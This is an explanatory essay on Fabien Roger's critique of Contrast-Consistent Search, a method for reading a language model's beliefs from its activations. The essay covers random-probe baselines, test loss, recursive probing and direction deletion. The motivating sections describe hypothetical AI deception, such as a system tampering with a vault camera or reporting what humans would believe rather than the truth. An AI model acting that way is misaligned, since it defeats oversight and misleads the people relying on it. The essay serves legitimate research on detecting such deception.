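# Fabien Roger's Reassessment of Contrast-Consistent Search

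## What was Contrast-Consistent Search supposed to show?

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for reading yes-or-no answers from a language model's internal computations instead of from its replies. Three months later, in March 2023, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher then at Redwood Research and now at Anthropic, published the blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, in which he re-ran and extended the paper's experiments. He confirmed that CCS finds something that separates right answers from wrong ones across many kinds of question, and does so better than chance would explain. But he also found many other places in the model's computations that work nearly as well, so he saw no reason to conclude that CCS had found what the model believes.

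### The problem of answers nobody can check

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written, and then usually to give answers that people rate highly. The first step teaches the model to repeat people's misconceptions, and the second teaches it to produce whatever earns a high rating, which on a hard question may be a convincing error. Burns and colleagues argued that larger models alone would probably not fix this, because the problem is that training rewards something other than truth, not that the models lack ability.

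Later evidence supports the worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on human feedback. The share of its answers that got the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In one benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more common. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which Roger co-wrote, warns that the problem may get worse as models move into fields where human feedback is less reliable.

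*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the general problem its name, ELK, and its standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. For each plan it could carry out, it predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video they like. Some plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one might tamper with the camera so that the video shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have predicted the tampering. ELK is the problem of getting the system to report it.

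Christiano and colleagues explain why training a model to answer questions about simple cases, where people know what happened, might not make it honest about hard ones. Training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model has worked out, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would conclude. The two give identical answers on every training question and differ only when the person is fooled. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces them. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his two co-authors worked, offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but the problem stayed open.

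A method that uses no labels looked attractive because it has no human answers to copy. Burns also argued that, for a method that never uses human judgement, questions people can check are much like questions they can't, so success on the first kind gives some evidence about the second. The Alignment Research Center wanted a training strategy that would work in the worst case, while Burns and colleagues treated ELK as an empirical problem on which they could make progress with existing models.

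### How the method works on one question

Instead of labels, CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For example, a researcher writes out the question "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts form a contrast pair. One of them is true, but CCS gets no information about which.

The researcher then runs the language model on each text. The model computes lists of numbers, called activations, and the researcher records the list at the last token (the final word or word fragment), which here is "Yes" or "No". In GPT-J, one of the models in the study, this list has 4,096 entries. The recorded activations are written φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "No" text.

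These two lists differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true while the other is false. Only the second difference matters here. To remove the first, the researcher does the same for hundreds of questions, averages all the "Yes" activations into μ⁺ and all the "No" activations into μ⁻, and subtracts each average from its own group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

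Both groups now have the same centre, so the word at the end should no longer give them away.

Next comes a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns a list of activations into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Researchers call θ the probe's "direction" because it can be pictured as an arrow in the space of activations. Training changes only θ and b, not the language model.

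What training minimises is the CCS loss. Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the one it gives to the "No" text. For each pair the loss has two terms:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would satisfy it perfectly, so the loss also includes a confidence term, which is small only if one of the two probabilities is near zero. The confidence term would not be enough by itself, because a probe that calls every text false would get a perfect score. Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that always answers 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. Training looks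 for the θ and b with the lowest average loss over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

To answer the question, the method averages the two estimates it now has of the probability of "Yes":

p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

In the example that is ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. Anything above 0.5 counts as "Yes".

A probe that gives 0.9 to the true text and 0.1 to the false one has exactly the same loss as a probe that gives the reverse, so CCS sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to settle this. On each test set, they scored both ways of labelling the groups and reported the better score. This adds one bit of supervision to an unsupervised method, and it means no probe can score below 50%. This is why Roger later compared CCS with untrained probes rather than with a coin flip.

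In an appendix, Burns and colleagues described a way to tell which group of statements is the false one without using the answers. It joins two statements from different groups with "and". One of the two must be false, so the combined statement is false, and whichever group the probe puts it in is the false one. They presented this as possible in principle but did not use it in their evaluations. Canavan and colleagues still use the answers, choosing the sign of their unsupervised probes by which one scores better.

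### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, dating from 2019 to 2021, on ten datasets. The questions included whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and which of two endings fits a story. The team used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with equal numbers of each answer, and phrased them in about nine ways.

They compared CCS with two other methods. The first, zero-shot prompting, asks the model the question and takes the answer it gives the higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so they also tested a calibrated version, which moves the threshold until half the answers fall on each side. Calibration raised mean accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The second method, a supervised probe, learns from the correct labels and serves as a ceiling.

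| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

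CCS's headline gain over calibrated prompting is four points, about a quarter of the distance to the ceiling. Much of that gain comes from T5. CCS scored highest in UnifiedQA, a version of T5 tuned for answering questions, but prompting was already good there and the gain was under two points. It scored lowest in GPT-J, which learned only to predict the next token. Roger called GPT-J the closest of the models he tested to those he "truly" cared about. CCS was also steadier than prompting, as its accuracy varied only about half as much when the wording of the question changed.

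A probe that Burns and colleagues trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. That is hard to explain if the probe merely picks up a quirk of one dataset. Burns and colleagues also tried a much cruder method, which takes the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair and uses the direction along which those differences vary most. It reached 70.1%, so building the logic of negation into the CCS loss improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

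The test closest to the paper's purpose put a misleading prefix before each question, a string of absurd answers such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The researchers hoped the model would imitate the nonsense in its replies while still representing the right answer internally. In UnifiedQA, the accuracy of calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

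This is the paper's best evidence that CCS can recover something the model's outputs do not contain, but it is weak. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, an early critical blog post, points out that the prefix seriously hurt prompting in only one of the six models, so the other five hardly tested CCS. Burns and colleagues themselves reported that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may come from the strangeness of the text rather than from the model imitating falsehoods. Even in UnifiedQA, CCS held up only on activations from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the question. In the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

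The same blog post raises the more basic problem that all these accuracies measure agreement with the correct answers, while the paper's goal was to find what the model knows. On questions people find easy, the truth, the model's belief and common human opinion are nearly always the same, so a high score doesn't show which of them the method has found.

### What Burns claimed and what he hoped

Burns conceded most of this from the start. In a December 2022 companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge …” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, he listed things he did not think the paper showed. He did not think it showed that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say, in current or future models. He also did not think it showed that CCS could recover knowledge beyond that of humans or catch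 a model that was actively deceiving people. He guessed that the models of the day represented roughly "what a human would say is true" and nothing further. He claimed only that one can sort answers into true and false with surprising accuracy from activations alone. Before the work, he had not been sure that anyone could do this better than chance.

His hopes were for a later model, "GPT-n", that knows things no human does. He expected such a model to represent whether a statement is actually true because this would help it predict text, since a passage that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. In a reply to a comment, he put the probability of this at about 75 to 80%, though much of that depended on being able to adjust the model's prompts or training. But the model would also represent what humans think, and CCS might find that instead of the truth. Human opinion is a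 truth-like feature, meaning that it behaves under negation much as truth does (someone who believes that cats are mammals denies that they are not).

Burns answered that there should be few such features. A model has good reason to keep track of whether a statement is true and whether a typical person would believe it, but little reason to track whether Bill Gates would believe it on every question. If there are only a few features, researchers could find them by running CCS once, then searching for a second feature uncorrelated with the first, and so on. One of these features would be the model's own belief. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, and Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits to identify the right one among two to eight. He thought that even needing ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, would make little difference.

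He also had ideas for getting those last bits without labels. On a question that no human can answer, a feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while a feature for the model's belief should be confident either way. A feature for "what a misaligned AI would say" would be harder to rule out, and he gave only a rough sketch of how to do it.

The plan depends on the list of truth-like features being short. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* disputes that it is short, because language models are very good at playing roles. A model that can speak for every political and philosophical outlook might hold hundreds of truth-like features that disagree with one another in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong. Neither side had counted these features, but three months later Roger ran a version of the repeated search that Burns had proposed.

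## How well does the probe work, and compared with what?

For *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger used two of the six models from the original study: UnifiedQA (11 billion parameters), where CCS had been most accurate, and GPT-J, where it had been least accurate. Like Burns and colleagues, he normally took activations from the last layer (for UnifiedQA, the last layer of the encoder). He ran each experiment with ten random seeds. He used a modified copy of the original code and warned that both public versions of the original code contained major bugs.

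For each model, Roger kept only the datasets it could "solve", meaning that a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. This makes sense for testing whether CCS can find information that is clearly there, but it limits the results to easier questions, where a simple classifier can find the right answer. In GPT-J, the supervised probes of Burns and colleagues averaged well below 90%, so the rule must exclude a good part of the original data. We can therefore learn little from Roger's experiments about hard or disputed questions. No one could apply his rule to questions beyond human knowledge either, because it requires the correct answers.

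The original datasets also favour CCS because they contain equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues trained only on such data, and that CCS does worse when the numbers are unequal. Someone who doesn't know the answers can't make sure that they are balanced.

### One probe for all the datasets

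Most of the results in Burns's paper came from probes that were each trained on one dataset. The researchers then tested some of these probes on other datasets. Burns had written that CCS classifies text as true or false "across a wide range of tasks", and Roger thought readers might take this to mean that one probe did all the tasks.

Roger trained a single probe on all the datasets that a model could solve, then compared its accuracy on each dataset with that of a probe trained on that dataset alone. The single probe did about as well, and in UnifiedQA it reached 92% accuracy.

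The current version of the original paper makes the same comparison on all ten datasets, without Roger's 90% rule. The single probe averages 71.5% and the separate probes 71.2%. The single probe does better in UnifiedQA (84.8% against 82.1%) and worse in RoBERTa (60.1% against 62.1%). Roger's 92% for UnifiedQA is higher than the paper's 84.8%, probably mostly because he chose easier datasets.

This result supports Burns. If one direction works for film reviews, news topics and story endings, CCS has found something these tasks share. Roger limited the conclusion to questions from standard datasets and added that nobody yet knew whether the shared feature was the model's belief, and Burns agreed.

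### Probes that nobody trained

Burns and colleagues had never measured how well an untrained probe does. Roger tested probes whose weights he drew at random from a normal distribution and rescaled to length one, like the probe that CCS training starts from. On some of the easy datasets, these random probes had an average accuracy of 75%.

The scoring rule, which keeps the better of the two labellings, explains very little of this. For someone who guesses on n questions, the average score under this rule is about

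0.5 + 0.4/√n

Most of the test sets have 400 questions, which gives 52%. COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, has 200, which gives 53%. The other 22 points or so must come from the activations.

A short derivation in Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, helps to explain how this can happen. CCS answers "Yes" when the averaged estimate p̃ is above 0.5, which is the case whenever p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Both probabilities come from the same increasing function σ and the same constant b, so the condition reduces to

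θ · [φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] > 0

The answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair. If these differences lie mostly along one line, pointing one way when "Yes" is right and the other way when "No" is right, almost any direction θ will partly align with that line. It will then sort many of the pairs correctly or get most of them backwards. If it gets most of them backwards, swapping the labels turns an accuracy of, for example, 25% into 75%.

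Burns took the result as a little more evidence that accurate directions are salient in the activations. But he disagreed with Roger's description of CCS as better than random "but not by a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, because UnifiedQA was tuned to answer questions and film reviews are among the easiest data. He remembered once trying something similar in a narrow setting and getting close to chance, and he asked for results on more combinations of models and datasets.

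Fry and colleagues provided some of these later that year. They averaged accuracy over five datasets, using ten random probes for the comparison:

| Model | Random probe | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 63.6% | 68.6% | 88.4% |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 62.9% | 83.1% | 91.4% |
| DeBERTa | 72.9% | 77.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0% | 55.1% | 75.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 71.1% | 86.7% |

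Burns was right that 75% is not typical. But the random probes still score well above chance, and the advantage of CCS over them is much smaller than in his example. On average, CCS cuts the error rate by a fifth, from 36% to 29%. In GPT-Neo, a next-token predictor like GPT-J, CCS does slightly worse than the random probes. Training the probe makes a large difference only in UnifiedQA's decoder.

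Burns accepted that later work should use random probes for comparison. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) used Roger's random probe as the floor for their experiments and a supervised probe as the ceiling.

However, random probes don't do well on every task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether random directions could tell prompts from a safety evaluation apart from ordinary user conversations. It used AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In all six models, both the average and the individual scores stayed close to 0.5 at every layer. The individual scores matter because reversing a direction turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so random directions could average 0.5 even if many of them separated the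 two groups. The prompts were not contrast pairs, so the groups differed in many ways besides the one of interest.

Roger's comparison uses a random probe on a trained language model, so it measures how much the search for a direction adds once the model has been trained. A random probe has learned nothing, so its 75% accuracy must come from the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomized the model instead. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of supervised probe on its activations for true and false statements about animals. The probes had AUROCs of 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50, while all four scored 1.0 with the model's real weights. The information these simple probes pick up in the real model therefore comes from the model's training, not from the probes themselves.

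### The loss on new questions

Roger called a probe "truth-like" if it had a low CCS loss on the test set, which contains questions it wasn't trained on. Burns and colleagues had reported test accuracy but not test loss. The first figure in their paper showed the distribution of probabilities for COPA in UnifiedQA, but they didn't say which questions the probabilities came from. When Roger asked, Burns told him they came from the training set.

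To judge whether a loss is low, Roger compared it with that of a probe that ignores the question and always gives the same probability p. Both halves of every pair then get p, and the loss is

L(p) = p² + (2p − 1)² = 5p² − 4p + 1

The derivative, 10p − 4, is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. (Roger's footnote misprints the second term as (2p² − 1)², but his values of 0.4 and 0.2 match the correct formula.) The best constant is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the confidence term rewards probabilities near zero but not those near one. Farquhar and colleagues, who credit Roger's footnote for this observation, saw no reason to want this bias, so they changed the confidence term to reward probabilities near either zero or one, which makes 0.4 and 0.6 equally good.

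On the test set, the trained probes sometimes had a CCS loss above 0.2, which is worse than the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input.

Yet their accuracy remained high. Suppose that the right answer is "Yes" and that the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 0.99 and the "No" text 0.95, so that two contradictory statements are both rated almost certainly true. The consistency term is (0.99 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.88 and the confidence term is 0.95² ≈ 0.90, so the loss is about 1.79, nearly nine times that of the constant probe. But the averaged answer is ½ (0.99 + 0.05) = 0.52, which is above 0.5 and so counts as a correct "Yes".

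Roger found that the probes often classified both versions as true or both as false, which produced a cluster of averaged answers around 0.5. They still tended to give the right version the higher probability, and accuracy depends only on that. He concluded that the probes had severely overfitted the training data, adapting to accidental features of those questions. In his view, CCS is useful because it locates a part of the activations that carries information about the answer, not because the direction it finds behaves like truth. The original training procedure already included mild regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. When Roger removed it, the test loss became much worse and accuracy fell somewhat. He recommended more data or stronger regularisation, and Burns called this a useful finding.

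Fry and colleagues suggested that researchers stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the probe for UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more extreme probabilities than the one for its decoder. But the encoder probe was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

Burns acknowledged that the paper should have said the illustration showed training data, and said his team had already corrected the conference version. But he didn't think the distinction between training and test data mattered much for a method that uses no labels, because researchers who want answers to questions no human can answer can include those questions in the training set. He saw CCS as a way of sorting examples into two groups, and cared more about the groups' accuracy than about the loss. A commenter replied that most papers on unsupervised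 learning do have a test set, and that the difference Roger had found shows why one is needed.

Burns's argument works if the aim is to answer a fixed list of questions, but it is less convincing as a defence of the claim that CCS finds truth-like features. UnifiedQA's encoder produces 1,024 activations for each text, while COPA has only 300 training questions, though each comes in about ten wordings. A probe with that many weights could become consistent on its training questions without finding anything like truth, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it has. Measuring accuracy also requires correct answers, which researchers would not have for questions beyond human knowledge. They would have to rely on signs such as the loss.

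### Words after the answer

Burns and colleagues nearly always put the answer at the end of the text, where CCS reads the activations. Roger reasoned that if CCS detects whether a statement is true, it should also be able to do so when more text follows the answer, since ordinary text rarely ends on the word that makes it true or false. To test this, he added the same suffix to both halves of each contrast pair: a full stop, a confirmation ("That's right!") or a request for a judgement ("Mark for this question:").

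In UnifiedQA the suffixes made no difference. In GPT-J's last layer the full stop didn't reduce accuracy either, but the two longer suffixes made CCS much less accurate. When Roger took the activations from eight layers earlier in the 28-layer model, CCS was much more accurate with these suffixes. With no suffix, or only a full stop, accuracy was about the same at both layers.

Roger's explanation, which he called speculative, is that UnifiedQA's encoder builds up abstract information for the decoder to use, so information about truth should be most available in the encoder's last layer. GPT-J, which has no separate encoder and decoder, may build up abstractions in its middle layers and then use them to predict the next token, leaving only what helps with that prediction in the last layer. Whether an answer was correct may affect the text right after it, but may matter much less after "That's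 right!"

One of Roger's results doesn't quite fit this. Supervised probes on GPT-J's last layer worked well even with the distracting suffixes, and he said he didn't know why. The information must still have been there in a form that a linear probe could use, but perhaps it was no longer prominent enough for a search without labels to find. Farquhar and colleagues suggested the same about one of their experiments, in which unsupervised methods scored around chance on a topic-classification task that a supervised probe could solve.

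In an appendix to the original paper, Burns and colleagues put the answer near the start of the prompt and the text of an Amazon review after it. CCS still reached 93.7% in DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions, almost the same as with the usual format. For GPT-J, they added an end-of-text marker because early tests suggested it could make a difference. Both observations fit Roger's finding that sensitivity to the last few words is a problem for GPT-J in particular.

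Burns found the suffix results helpful and compared them with his team's finding that middle layers are more robust to misleading prompts. He wanted more work on why models like GPT-J behave differently. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang took up this question in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* and improved CCS on such models by replicating an earlier modification of the method.

Roger advised using middle layers for models of this type. A more recent comparison is broadly consistent with that advice, though it tests only the mildest suffix, a full stop. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, reading the activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. Average accuracy was the same at both positions on film reviews (87%) and product reviews (93%). On one dataset of inferences between sentences, it rose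 from 71% at the answer to 85% at the full stop, while on COPA it fell from 59% to 48%. Neither position was better overall, and on the harder datasets accuracy also depended on the random starting point.

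## Is there one truth direction or many?

Random probes did so well on the easy datasets that Roger suspected many directions in the activations would separate right answers from wrong ones. That would be a problem for Burns's plan, which requires a short list of truth-like features. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tried to count these directions.

### Twenty probes at right angles

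Roger took the idea for the experiment from the researcher Nora Belrose and called it Recursive CCS. The first round is ordinary CCS, which gives a direction θ₁. The second round runs CCS again but allows only directions orthogonal to θ₁ (at right angles to it), the third allows only directions orthogonal to both earlier ones, and so on. Deleting θ₁ from the data has the same effect. If d is θ₁ rescaled to length one, each list of activations x becomes

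x′ = x − (d · x) d

Every x′ has a value of zero along d, so no later linear probe can use that direction.

Roger ran 20 rounds. When he trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly from the first round to the last. The drop was especially small in UnifiedQA, where deleting the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. He concluded that at least 20 orthogonal directions were good candidates for the model's belief, and that ordinary CCS probably finds just one of them.

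Roger found supervised probes about as "leaky" as CCS, so the lack of labels doesn't explain why so much information remains after removing a direction. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a similar procedure for removing information such as gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Deleting one classifier's direction is often not enough, because several directions can each capture part of the same relation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports that this procedure needs 10 to 15 rounds to remove gender.

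Choosing one of 20 directions takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information. That is more than the one to three bits Burns usually imagined, but fewer than the ten he thought would still be manageable. Roger's estimate was much higher because he noticed that adding good directions together often gives another good direction. If each of the 20 can be either in or out of the sum, there are

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

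candidates, so identifying the right one takes at least 20 bits. The experiments behind this step are the least documented in the post. In a footnote, Roger explained that the sums work once one adjusts the size and the constant of the probe, but that he had tested this with an old version of his code and had left the results out.

The estimate also assumes that each direction is a separate candidate for what the model believes. If all million probes give the same answers, nobody needs to choose between them.

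### Repeated runs find similar directions

Roger found that repeated runs of CCS ended in roughly the same direction even though many good ones were available, at least where CCS was accurate (in UnifiedQA, and on film reviews in GPT-J). He ran it ten times on a single dataset, with different random starting points, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. This is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. He noted that even a similarity of 0.4 is "quite big" in spaces with this many dimensions.

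The cosine similarity of two random vectors of length one in d dimensions is a sum of d small products, which are as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel out. The sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for GPT-J's 4,096. A similarity of 0.4 is therefore about 13 standard deviations from zero in UnifiedQA and 26 in GPT-J. The runs started from random directions that were almost orthogonal to one another, so training must have made their directions more similar.

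But two directions with a similarity of 0.4 are still 66 degrees apart, and the component of one along the other accounts for only 0.4² = 16% of its squared length. This leaves plenty of room for other directions that work about as well. The seed test shows which direction CCS tends to find when unconstrained, while Recursive CCS shows how well it does once that direction is ruled out. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pulls CCS towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, which may explain this tendency. Such a pull would make the results repeatable whether or not the direction represents the model's belief.

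### One deletion that removes everything

Roger then deleted the mean-difference direction, which he computed by subtracting the average normalised activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. This reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. By comparison, deleting the direction that CCS finds lowers accuracy in UnifiedQA by one percentage point.

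This looks odd at first. If a single direction contains all the information, why doesn't CCS find it? A small example with two activations helps. Let the label y be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let z be random noise that has nothing to do with y (normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and suppose the model computes

x = y(1, 0) + z(1, 1) = (y + z, z)

The direction (1, −1) classifies perfectly, because (y + z) − z = y and the noise cancels. But deleting it leaves the part of x along (1, 1), which depends on y + 2z, and the sign of y + 2z still matches the label 69% of the time. The direction (1, 0) is a worse classifier, because it gives y + z, but deleting it leaves only (0, z), which does not depend on y. The direction (1, 0) is also the mean-difference direction, because the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

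| Direction | Accuracy as a classifier | Best linear accuracy after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 100% | 69% |
| (1, 0) | 84% | 50% |

With less noise, much more information remains. If z has a standard deviation of 0.25, a linear probe still reaches 98% accuracy after (1, −1) is deleted, a small drop like the one in Roger's experiment.

Schouten and Bloem describe the same distinction in general terms. A probe can learn the direction that best separates two classes, or the direction along which moving a representation turns a "true" into a "false". In the example, changing y while keeping z fixed moves x along (1, 0), although (1, −1) separates the classes better. The two directions coincide if the model represents its other features orthogonally to the one of interest, but in general they differ. CCS looks for the direction that separates the classes. Schouten and Bloem's reformulation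 of CCS doesn't distinguish between the two directions, because its equations force them to be the same.

Whether there is one truth direction or many matters to researchers who delete a feature to see whether the model uses it. If they delete only the direction CCS found and the model behaves as before, it may still be using the same information from another direction. Roger therefore called CCS ill-suited to such experiments. Burns agreed and thought that even supervised linear probes were probably the wrong tool for them.

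Finding the mean-difference direction requires the correct answers. Burns suggested getting around this by letting CCS sort the statements into two groups and taking the difference between the groups' averages. In the example this works perfectly, because (1, −1) makes no mistakes, so its two groups are the true classes. A less accurate probe would probably give a biased result, because its mistakes aren't random. It sorts statements by their position along its own direction, which exaggerates the difference between the groups along that direction.

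### Is the result about language models or about averages?

A commenter on Roger's post built artificial data with two separate dimensions that each predicted the label. After deleting the mean-difference direction, the commenter could not find a linear classifier with decent accuracy. The commenter suggested that Roger's result might reflect a fact about linear algebra rather than about language models or CCS.

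A theorem published a few months later largely supports this. It appears in *LEACE* (2023), a paper Belrose co-wrote on removing a concept from a representation while changing the representation as little as possible. *LEACE* calls data "linearly guarded" if no linear predictor achieves a lower loss than one that gives the same output for every input. It proves that, for convex losses such as the one in logistic regression, data are linearly guarded if and only if the classes have the same mean.

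One half of the proof assumes that the classes have equal means. Any linear score s(x) = θ · x + b then has the same average c in both classes. For a convex loss, the average loss over many scores is never lower than the loss at the average score, so always answering c is at least as good as using s. In the other half, the means differ, and a predictor can improve on the constant by varying its score slightly along the direction of the mean difference.

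Deleting the mean-difference direction makes the class means equal for any data and labels. The theorem therefore implies that a supervised logistic regression probe will fail afterwards, regardless of what the activations represent.

Roger agreed that nothing about the result was specific to neural networks, but he said it wasn't trivial or always true, because outliers can distort a mean. Suppose nine in ten true statements have a value of +1 and the tenth has −9, while nine in ten false statements have −1 and the tenth has +9. Both classes have a mean of zero, yet answering "true" for every positive value is right 90% of the time. The theorem still holds because it concerns loss, not accuracy. The outliers would add so much to the loss that logistic regression would do best to ignore the input.

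*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that equal means don't force AUROC down to 0.5. In the example just given, it would be 0.81. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, whose paper gave Roger the idea for his deletion, suggest replacing the mean with a version of the median, which resists outliers but takes a lot of computation in many dimensions. They also show that the deletion only affects linear probes. After they removed gender from word embeddings this way, a non-linear classifier could still recover it with 81.6% accuracy.

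The drop in CCS's accuracy is a little more informative than the drop for the supervised probes, because the theorem doesn't cover CCS, whose loss isn't convex and uses no labels. CCS's accuracy falls to about 50%, which suggests that the activations have no large outliers of this kind, or at least none that CCS can exploit. But this only describes the shape of the data, and we can't infer from it how many truth-like features the model has.

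### What twenty directions have in common

Roger took the deletion result to mean that the 20 directions were not due to some "intrinsic redundancy" in the data. Alex Mennen, another commenter, disagreed. He imagined a list of n numbers, each equal to X plus a tiny amount of independent noise. Each number is an excellent measure of X, so there are n orthogonal directions that each contain almost all the information. Yet subtracting the average from every number removes X completely. Deleting a single direction can therefore remove a feature even from extremely redundant data, and Mennen argued that something like this must be happening whenever several orthogonal probes all recover a feature well.

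Roger conceded that his definition of redundancy was ungenerous. He had wanted to rule out the idea that redundancy makes it hopeless to look for one direction whose deletion removes all the information about truth. He offered a simpler example than Mennen's, in which all true statements are at (1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, …, −1), so each coordinate alone classifies them perfectly.

Roger and Mennen continued to disagree about why CCS leaves so much information behind. Roger attributed it to the feature being non-linear "in a regular way". Mennen replied that CCS was never trained to remove information. If the true statements are at (1, 1) and the false ones at (−1, −1), a probe that copies the first coordinate has as low a loss as one that averages both, so training doesn't favour the average. He added that if a linear function v · x gives the label exactly, multiplying v by the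 covariance matrix of the data gives the direction to delete. In the example with y and z, this turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is the correct direction. Mennen's argument is stronger because it explains the leftover information without assuming anything non-linear.

His example also undermines Roger's description of the 20 probes as using "completely different information". Orthogonal directions have different weights, but their outputs can be almost perfectly correlated. Burns originally proposed searching for uncorrelated features instead.

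A search for uncorrelated features would also have had difficulty on Roger's data. If two probes each answer "Yes" half the time and their answers are uncorrelated, they agree on half the questions. If their accuracies are a and b, they must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, so their average accuracy can't exceed 75%. On questions that people find easy, the model's belief and human opinion would both be far more accurate than that, so they would be strongly correlated and the search would miss one of them.

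### Do the probes give different answers?

Burns cared less about the number of directions than about how many are "functionally" different, meaning that they sort statements into different groups. His best guess was that true and false statements form two well-separated clusters. In a space with a thousand dimensions, one can tilt the plane between two such clusters in many ways without touching either. The tilted planes would have different directions but give the same answers. He therefore didn't think Roger had shown that the model's belief would be hard to find, and he read the deletion experiment as a sign that there was functionally just one truth-like feature.

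The first part of this reply is convincing and greatly weakens the 20-bit argument, but the second part isn't convincing. Suppose a model represents its own belief in the first coordinate and what people believe in the second. On questions where the two agree, every statement is at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), as in Roger's simple example. Deleting the mean-difference direction (1, 1) removes everything, so by Burns's reasoning the model has one feature. But a statement that the model believes and people reject is at (1, −1), where the two coordinates give opposite answers. The deletion experiment gives the same result whether the model has one feature or two, as long as the features agree on the test questions.

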